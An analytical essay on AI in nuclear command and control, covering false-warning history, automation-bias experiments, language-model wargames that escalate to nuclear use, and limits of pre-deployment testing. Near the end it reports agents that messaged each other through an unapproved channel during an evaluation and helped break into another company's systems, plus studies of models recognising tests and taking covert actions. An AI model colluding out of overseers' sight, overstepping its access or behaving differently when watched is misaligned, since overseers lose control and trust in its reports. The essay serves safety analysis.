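Brown concluded from the 1979 incident that the system corrects errors before they cascade dangerously. Scott Sagan's research on near misses supports a more pessimistic view. He argues that the same false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine during training, and one appeared at first to threaten the United States, prompting another Threat Assessment Conference.

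The record is also small. Hart and Goldwater list four such conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, all of which ended correctly. Petrov's case makes five. Even if people wrongly accepted 45% of serious false warnings, they would still correctly reject five in a row about one time in 20. The crews had more practice than the four conferences suggest, since they also held 147 lower-level conferences on possible threats to North America in those 18 months, about two a week, though most of those were much easier to dismiss.

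Counting more cases would not remove the bias. If officers and a leader had accepted a false warning and launched, records of it might not have survived. Historians can study only cases in which someone stopped the warning, or in which a leader believed it but held back. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 is a partial exception, because the false warning got past the people meant to filter it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, reported that it led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

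Conventional air defence gives a less selective sample of false warnings, because people survive its failures and investigate them. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Humans were in the loop, but they had no independent picture of the sky good enough to show that the classification was wrong.

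### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Researchers can measure it in laboratory experiments by deliberately giving people wrong advice, which they can't do with historical records.

The largest experiment on a national-security task is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI tool and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

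If this pattern held for officers, a short introductory course on AI might make them trust it more than they should. But the participants were members of the public who worked alone, could not telephone a radar site, and had nothing at stake. The task resembles one step in a warning officer's job, classifying an unclear object, and provides little evidence about how a team with several sources of data would act.

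An older study of pilots is closer in that respect. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. An automated message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed normal readings. The pilots generally shut down the engine, and about two-thirds later remembered seeing a further sign of fire that had not been there. Like the officers of 1979, they were trained professionals with independent data in front of them, but they generally followed the warning. However, an unnecessary engine shutdown is a much less serious mistake than a launch, and pilots learn to treat a possible fire as urgent.

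*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

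If the human check in the event tree for fabricated threat data failed that often, instead of 5% of the time, the estimated frequency of an accidental launch would be 6.5 times Saltini and Pan's ceiling. Warning officers are better trained than students, so they probably do better, but no published experiment appears to have tested serving missile-warning crews on AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Participants in a February 2025 workshop agreed that more psychological research was needed on how people react to different ways of presenting options, with and without AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

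### The president's decision

A warning that the officers don't stop reaches the president, who has far less practice handling one. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual-reality experiment called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card with the president's authentication codes. Each participant plays a president whose advisers report an incoming missile attack and present several options for a nuclear strike. The participant has only minutes to choose. Press accounts of early trials in 2021 reported that most participants ordered a strike.

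The simulation recreates the time pressure and the limited list of options better than a questionnaire can. It does not measure automation bias, because the advice comes from people and is not compared with AI advice. The participants also knew that nobody would die, which might make them more willing to launch than a real president would be. But a real president would be more frightened and might have just woken up.

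The result is still a reason to be cautious about treating the leader as an additional safeguard. Once officers and advisers have presented an attack as real, a president has little basis for disagreeing.

### Rejecting a real warning

An officer trained to doubt every alarm would stop every real warning as well as every false one. In June 1980, after three false alerts in two weeks, Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An adversary could cause several false alarms before an attack so that people would doubt the real one.

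People also misread correct data as signs of an attack. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Greater trust in the computer might have saved the passengers, so teaching people only to distrust AI would be a poor remedy.

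Accepting a false warning could do more harm than rejecting a real one, because it could start a nuclear war that would not otherwise happen. If the president rejected a real warning, the United States could lose its land-based missiles and some of its command system, but it could still retaliate. Wright pointed out in 2015 that even if a Russian attack destroyed every American ICBM, submarines would still carry hundreds of warheads.

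Reversible precautions reduce the conflict. SAC's crews could start their engines before anyone knew whether the warning was true, and shut them down afterwards. But an adversary may see the precautions. When journalists asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and so start a chain reaction, a defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

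### Remedies for over-reliance

The most direct remedy is to let officers see the sensor data and require them to check it. Until 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. That year the Air Force began requiring him, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors. NORAD also installed a display of its outgoing messages, which it previously could not see. An equivalent rule for an AI summary would require the officer to check at least one source that the model had not processed. The officer's display should also show which working sensors had detected nothing.

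Showing the software's uncertainty is less dependable. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memo to Brzezinski. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Petrov's computer also gave its false warning a high confidence rating. Engineers cannot easily check such ratings because the kind of attack these systems are meant to detect has never happened.

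Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this on 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation, but they liked these designs least. If there were time, a warning officer could record her own view of the raw data before opening the AI summary. The Federation of American Scientists workshop considered AI less worrying where people can validate its output without time pressure, which is rarely possible in missile warning.

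Training can include planted errors, so that people see the software make mistakes before they matter. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 participants running a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but could still follow a wrong one. The sample was small. Planted errors also teach people to look for those kinds of error, so trainers would have to keep inventing new ones. They would also have to include correct warnings that look doubtful, or officers would learn to reject every warning.

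The errors must stay in the training system. The attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was a simulation, and the Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test facility to prevent a repeat, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. An exercise for an AI-assisted crew would need the same separation from live systems, including any model that learns from the data it processes or keeps a record of earlier warnings.

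## Whether simulated crises reveal emergent escalation

The officers who faced a false warning in 1979 and 1980 could look for data that contradicted it. A crisis between two states that both use AI may escalate without any false information for officers to find. Each side's software may report the other's movements accurately and recommend a sensible precaution, but the two precautions together may still push both states towards war.

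### How two working systems can escalate

Suppose State A sends surveillance aircraft towards a disputed island because it fears a surprise attack. State B's analysis tool finds that such flights have preceded attacks, and recommends dispersing mobile missiles so a strike could not destroy them. State A's tool detects the dispersal, which also looks like preparation for an attack, and recommends putting bombers on alert. Both tools identified every movement correctly, and each precaution would have made sense if the other side had not reacted to it.

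Whether the exchange dies out depends on both states' tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's tool recommends a response 1.2 times as large as the move that prompted it. If B's tool recommends responses only 0.7 times as large, each full exchange multiplies the scale of the moves by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the crisis fades. If B's factor is 1.1, each exchange multiplies the scale by 1.32, and after ten exchanges the moves are about 16 times as large. Engineers in State A could test their own tool for years without learning which outcome to expect, because it depends partly on B's tool, which they have never seen.

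AI could also shorten the time between moves. If the first response takes 24 hours and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the first five responses take 46.5 hours and all the others would fit into the next 90 minutes. No staff could keep up that pace, so at some point people would either stop the exchange or accept recommendations without examining them. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could speed up escalation spirals and overwhelm leaders with information.

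### The flash crash and its limits as an analogy

The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm had set a program to sell a very large number of futures contracts at a rate that rose with trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which increased trading volume and made the first program sell faster. The programs were following their instructions, but their interaction helped cause a crash that nobody had intended.

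The analogy with trading programs supports the claim that interacting programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted. It is less useful for forecasting war, because trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, whereas the military tools that STRATCOM describes only advise people. Governments can also telephone each other to explain military movements, which trading programs could not do.

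In other respects a military crisis would be worse. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards, but no outside body can pause two armed forces. A missile strike also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades. Low prices help a market correct itself by eventually attracting buyers, but a state that looks weak in a crisis may be attacked.

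### What a simulated crisis can find

A government cannot start a nuclear crisis to test its software, so researchers use wargames, in which people or programs make decisions for imaginary states. Wargames can produce a sequence of events that nobody thought to put in a fault tree. Researchers can also replay a simulated crisis with one condition changed, which they cannot do with a real one.

A game that escalates does not by itself show that the escalation is emergent. Researchers would need to run each AI system against an opponent whose moves they had fixed in advance, and then run the two systems against each other. If neither escalated against the fixed moves but both escalated against each other, the interaction would be responsible. If one system escalated against every opponent, engineers could have found the problem by testing it alone. None of the studies below made this comparison.

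### Games with human players

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led Green State, whose treaty ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers scripted Purple's moves, which escalated over three rounds from pressure on the ally to widespread conventional strikes, including on Green's early-warning radars.

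The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had integrated AI into its military and government, while the other did not know. Everything else was the same.

Players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI responded to the widespread strikes with stronger conventional attacks than players who did, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, the severity of their first response, the parts of Purple's network they attacked or the nuclear risk they perceived.

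CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but these games can't support that conclusion. With 14 or 15 players in each group, a study would usually miss even a large effect. If ignorance of the rival's AI raised the share of players who chose some option from 40% to 60%, a standard test would miss the difference about four times in five. The one significant result is also uncertain, because the researchers made at least six comparisons. If AI had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about one in four.

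The players' discussions are more useful than the statistics. Both groups wanted more surveillance near Purple but worried that Purple's AI might mistake it for preparation to attack. These experienced officials identified the pathway from the island example themselves, but they sent the surveillance anyway because they thought they needed the information. Some players also feared that attacking Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated data and make its advice worse.

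CSIS plays down the danger of misreading. It argues that wars are rare in the historical record, so a system trained on it would treat extra surveillance as routine. This might hold for a tool that estimates probabilities from past cases. The argument is less reassuring for a language model, or for a warning tool that its designers have made sensitive to rare events.

Nobody in these games used AI to make a decision, and Purple's moves did not depend on what the players did. The games therefore tested how people respond to beliefs about a rival's AI, but not how two AI systems respond to each other.

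Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a much larger series of games, with 580 players, for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against its rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Players who learned that their own system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that were confident in their cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because they attacked the rival's forces more aggressively. Vulnerability also encouraged some teams to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it.

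That result suggests a slower form of escalation. If one state finds a way into another's command system, the other may automate its retaliation so that a cyberattack cannot prevent it. Both would be acting to protect themselves, but an accidental launch would become more likely.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models made it easier to simulate crises in which software plays every side. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that another model generated the consequences of each decision, and that the possible actions ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, which was often sudden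 and hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. The game did not include nuclear options. Both studies are mainly of historical interest because they used models that are now several generations old.

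*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study with newer models. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

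On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The simulation showed the rival this action without revealing that it was accidental.

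At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took any nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated on its next turn only 25% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
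| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

News coverage reported these results differently. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to nuclear threats and similar signals, whereas Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to tactical use. Both are correct, because both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games and at least one side used tactical weapons in 20 of the 21. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%, which is close to the rate per player, since Payne's percentages imply that 32 of the 42 players used tactical weapons.

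Only one of the three all-out nuclear wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war.

One of these games is the best candidate for emergent escalation in the study. After GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for 18 turns, Gemini concluded that it was unlikely to go nuclear and predicted a large conventional attack. With the deadline approaching, GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of limited nuclear strikes, which the accident turned into all-out war. The result depended on the reputation GPT-5.2 had built, Gemini's reading of it, the deadline and chance, so asking either model a single question could not have produced this sequence.

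Even so, Payne had no scripted opponents for comparison, so it is unclear how much escalation came from the interaction. He suggests that conflict moves faster when each side finds the other credible, based partly on a game in which two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which also found each other credible, played for 40 turns, and one game per pair is too few to draw a conclusion from.

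Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Payne's software inserted them at random, so the figure reflects a setting he chose. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistakenly treats the 86% as the share of games in which models went further than their own reasoning supported.

### How much depends on the rules

A model's choices in a wargame also depend heavily on its instructions. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. He had also told the models that one leader was unpredictable, so Gemini may partly have been playing its assigned role when it described its unpredictability as a strategic tool.

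League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same escalation in their own game but at first did not. The game involved two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

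This suggests that escalation comes from the objective rather than a general tendency in the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, instead attribute it to training texts that are full of coercion and deterrence theory but have comparatively few examples of de-escalation. The two explanations are compatible, since an objective might trigger what a model learned from such texts.

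League and Dawson admit they cannot tell which is right. They ran each version only a few times. If they ran each one three times, seeing no nuclear use would be consistent with a true rate as high as 63%. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. Researchers could separate these effects by running the same crisis with and without an objective, and with and without a menu, repeating each of the four combinations many times.

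The language a model reasons in can affect its recommendations as much as the scenario does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version the state was already winning, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93% when Touchent told the model to write all its analysis in English, and was 37% when the instruction was to reason in Japanese.

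An instruction about the language of the analysis unexpectedly more than doubled the rate of nuclear strikes in at least one model. Language had little or no effect on most of the other models, mainly because they recommended a strike in nearly every run.

Three of the recent studies used GPT-5.2, so their designs can be compared. The figures for the third come from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test developed by researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI.

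| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose or reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Choose the final move against a defenceless opponent, with orders to win | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Lead a state through a whole crisis against another model | 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a short scenario | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the difference arises because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 27% of games, still much less than 64%. The rest of the difference could come from the interaction between models, or from the deadlines, the menu and the goal of winning. The studies cannot separate these explanations, but they show that it makes little sense to speak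 of a single rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear use.

### Models as advisers

In Payne's and Rivera's studies, the models played heads of state. Governments say they will keep people in charge, so the more realistic concern is a model that advises a person or prepares the information that person uses to decide.

Jensen and colleagues come closer to this role, though they stress that their multiple-choice format does not imitate real use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. Eight models recommended a course of action for various real states. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers on escalation recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats.

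A model gave the same recommendation in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice, and one who kept asking could stop when he got the answer he wanted.

Consistent advice could still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

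The models' advice also varied with the state they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this need not be bias, because nuclear doctrines differ, and they have no human answers for comparison. Even so, if both sides in a crisis used the same model, it might recommend different levels of force to each, and a team that had tested it only with American scenarios would underestimate how forceful its advice to the other side was.

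A real incident suggests that a model can contribute to a crisis without recommending anything. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle's headline overstates the danger, because an interception might not have led to war. But the incident is a clear example of indirect integration, much like the hypothetical fuel trucks, and a wargame with models as presidents would not have revealed it.

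None of these studies put human teams with AI advisers on both sides of a crisis. That experiment would be slower and more expensive than connecting two models, but it would come much closer to what armed forces are planning. It would show whether people slow the interaction between the two sides, or whether automation bias leads them to relay their software's recommendations.

### Threats that nobody can withdraw

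A state could also make its AI part of a threat. If it convinced a rival that the AI would launch nuclear weapons automatically once the rival crossed some line, the rival could not hope that a human leader would lose his nerve.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and members of the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, with nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. They found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

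The participants answered questions about an imaginary crisis, so their answers may not predict what a government would do with an ally under attack. Members of parliament are still much closer to such decisions than the usual survey participants. The experiment also measured only one side's reaction and did not allow NATO to answer with an automated threat of its own.

If both sides made such threats, a nuclear war could start even if each machine did exactly what its owner had announced. Suppose Russia's system would launch if NATO troops entered Estonia, and a NATO system would launch if Russian troops crossed a certain river. Either side might cross the other's line by accident or because it misunderstood where the line was. Nobody could then overrule the machine, which is also what makes the threat credible. Schwartz and Horowitz present their finding as a warning that states may find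 automation tempting, not as a recommendation.

Payne's models responded to threats very differently, usually by escalating further, though Payne did not test automated threats. If an AI adviser underestimated a threat that a human leader would have taken seriously, it could encourage the leader to do what the threat was meant to deter.

### Coordination among AI agents

Emergent behaviour can also arise within one side's systems. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on an incident involving a large number of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity evaluation, but they exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and many helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

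The incident did not involve a nuclear system, and nothing suggests that a nuclear command uses agents in this way. The agents could also act on computer networks, whereas a tool that summarises warnings only has to produce text. The incident is relevant because it happened outside a wargame and because people had assumed that the agents were separate. A command that asked ten agents to assess a warning could treat their agreement as ten independent opinions only if the agents could not communicate. Engineers would therefore have to test the agents as a group and monitor every channel they could use to exchange information.

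### From a pathway to a probability

Even a realistic simulation starts with a crisis already under way. At best, it estimates how often that kind of crisis would end in nuclear use, and analysts would still need to know how often such crises occur.

Estimating nuclear risk from Payne's results without asking how realistic the games are would be misleading. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the most likely value for the annual chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia is 2%. Multiplying this by the 95% of Payne's games that included tactical nuclear use would give an annual risk of 1.9%, or 190,000 times Saltini and Pan's ceiling. But if human leaders behaved like the models, the Cuban missile crisis and most later crises between nuclear-armed states would probably have ended in nuclear use, and none of them did.

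Unlike a real crisis, a simulation has no real stakes. Human players also know that nobody will die, but they can imagine their own city under attack. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who suggests that AI models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them." Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Touchent had to present the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike.

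Payne himself wants researchers to calibrate such simulations against known patterns of human reasoning. League and Dawson make a similar demand of all wargames, including those with human players. They say wargames often have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables. They also point out that games encourage players to act, while real leaders can often wait. A game that offers a choice of attacks every turn may therefore produce more escalation than a real crisis would, whether the players are humans or AI models.

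Researchers could also model the whole system instead of only its leaders. In work for the European Leadership Network, Pogrebna and colleagues propose using digital twins, which are computer models that imitate a real system closely enough to experiment on. Analysts could use a digital twin of nuclear decision-making to simulate AI together with cyberattacks, deepfakes and damaged satellites, changing one at a time to see which combinations shorten the warning time or mislead leaders. But the twin's builders would have to guess the rival's procedures and how frightened people behave. The simulations could show what follows from those guesses, including consequences the builders didn't expect, but not whether the guesses were right.

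A command can guard against some escalation pathways without knowing how likely they are. The CSIS players worried that a rival's AI would mistake surveillance flights for preparation to attack. A state could reduce that danger by telling its rival about the flights in advance, and it would lose very little by doing so even if the rival's software would never have made the mistake. A measure with greater drawbacks, such as keeping bombers on the ground during a crisis, would be harder to justify based on a game.

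## Whether testing before deployment can find these pathways

Wargame designers have to invent most of a crisis, but a command can test the actual software it plans to install. It can do this in at least five ways, each of which finds faults the others miss.

### What each kind of test can detect

In a component benchmark, testers give a model many inputs with known answers and count its errors. Suppose they give a summary tool 1,000 old intelligence messages and it invents a detail in its summaries of ten of them. If the tool reads 500 messages a night, the command should expect about five invented details a night. The benchmark does not measure whether an officer would notice them, or what the next program would do with them.

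In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the system fail. They might hide instructions in a message, slightly alter a satellite image or corrupt some of the training data. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks do not rule one out, because a foreign intelligence service may have better ideas than the testers.

Operator trials test the person and the tool together. Officers use the tool at the end of a night shift, with telephones ringing, while testers plant errors in its output. An officer who catches 19 of 20 planted errors in the morning might catch only 10 at 4 a.m., and a benchmark of the software alone would not reveal the difference. But the officers know that no missiles are coming, so the trial cannot reproduce the fear they would feel during a real warning.

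A full-chain exercise connects the sensors, programs and people, so an error can travel from one to the next. This makes it the best test for cascades, if the scenario triggers them. For example, to expose the loop between alarms and reported tension, testers have to run the exercise long enough for each program to react to the other. Such exercises occupy many people and systems, so a command can run only a few scenarios.

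In silent operation, the new tool runs beside the existing system and only the testers see its output. The live data include damaged labels, unusual weather and other oddities that a simulator may leave out. However, nobody acts on the output, so silent operation cannot show how people would respond to it or reveal feedback loops that pass through their decisions.

### What the proposed framework would miss

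The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes three of these tests for AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of nuclear warheads. Testers would measure how often a model fabricates information under a wide range of realistic conditions, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks on the system to see how the software and its operators behave.

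STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would carry out the assessments. Under the memo's proposals, CDAO and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs between military requirements and weapons programmes. AI specialists could then raise objections before a system's design was settled.

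These tests would be much better than a promise to keep a human in the loop. But they cover only one AI system and its operators, while many of the pathways in earlier sections depend on connections to other systems.

| Pathway | Would the three proposed tests find it? |
|---|---|
| A language model invents a missile movement | Probably, if it does so fairly often |
| A tired officer accepts the invention | Probably |
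| An attacker hides instructions in a message | Yes, if the testers try a similar attack |
| One AI filter makes two sensors give the same false alarm | Only if testers run both sensors together |
| A warning program and an intelligence program drive each other's readings upward | Only if testers connect them |
| A tracking program deletes a false launch, but the warning summary keeps it | Only if testers include both programs |
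| A conventional planning tool passes on a false count of missile launchers | No, because the tool is outside the framework |
| A rival's software misreads a precaution | No, because the rival's software is unavailable |

The memo says its list of AI problems is not exhaustive, so a command could add full-chain exercises without changing the basic design. Adding tools used outside NC3 would be harder, because STRATCOM and CDAO may not know which ones influence nuclear advice.

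### Thirty million trials

A test that finds no failures still leaves some uncertainty about the true failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so pn is about 3 and the bound is:

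p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 trials. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million with the same confidence, they would need about 30 million failure-free trials. If the system failed once during testing, they would need about 47 million trials in total.

A computer running one trial a second could finish 30 million in just under a year. If each trial involved an officer for ten minutes, a single team working day and night would need about 570 years. Computer trials also have to be independent. Testers can learn a great deal about 500 recorded events by running 30 million slight variations on them, but the results are not 30 million separate pieces of evidence.

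Saltini and Pan's proposed ceiling of 1 in 10,000,000 also applies per year, not per trial. If a command handles 100 alarms a year, fewer than one alarm in a billion could lead to a mistaken launch. Demonstrating that would take three billion trials.

Testing each safeguard separately seems to offer a way out. The event tree for fabricated threat data assumed these failure rates:

| Safeguard | Assumed failure rate | Trials without a failure needed to support it |
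|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 0.01 | 300 |
| Human check | 0.05 | 60 |
| Leader's decision | 0.001 | 3,000 |

That is only 3,360 trials, but the officers have to be tested on errors the automatic check missed, since those are the ones they would see in service. If the check misses one fabrication in 100, testers need about 6,000 fabrications to find 60 for the officers. Testing the president would require 3,000 fabrications that both the check and the officers had missed. Testers would need about six million to find that many, and no president will sit through 3,000 drills.

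Silent operation has the same limit. The event tree used an assumed rate of one fabrication of threat data by the AI every ten years. Supporting that rate would take 30 years of silent operation without a fabrication. One year without a fabrication rules out only rates above about three a year.

Testing can therefore show that a tool is too dangerous much more easily than it can show that it is safe enough. If officers miss ten of the first 20 planted errors, the command can tell that it has a problem without running 30 million trials.

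### Attacks that nobody has recorded

Testers can replay ten years of sensor records from days without an attack and count how often a new filter raises a false alarm. They have no recording of a large nuclear attack, so they cannot count how often the filter would miss one. Missile tests provide some real launches, but usually one or a few at a time and often from known sites.

Designers fill the gap with synthetic data from simulations. Suppose they assume that an attack would begin with hundreds of missiles from known silo fields. They train a filter on simulated attacks of this kind, then test it on 10,000 more, and it passes every test. A real attack might begin with three missiles from a submarine, which the filter has learned to treat as clutter. The tests would not reveal this error, because all 10,000 share the designers' assumption about how an attack would begin.

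A separate team could build the test simulator without seeing the training data. This would catch some of the designers' private assumptions, but both teams might rely on the same intelligence estimate of how the enemy would attack.

Participants in a February 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded that AI is most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can oversee the results. They considered it riskiest where the stakes are high and there is less real data and less scope for oversight. Because there is less real data to test against, tests are weakest for the high-stakes uses that need them most.

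### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in a test if it can tell the test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

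*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI models were less likely to take covert actions, such as withholding information, when they were aware that they were being evaluated. Neither study involved military tools, but both undermine the assumption that test results carry over to real use.

A warning tool might behave differently in exercises than in ordinary use without any intention to deceive. If it has learned that attacks occur only in exercises, it would promptly report a simulated launch during an exercise but might dismiss the same signal on an ordinary night as a sensor fault.

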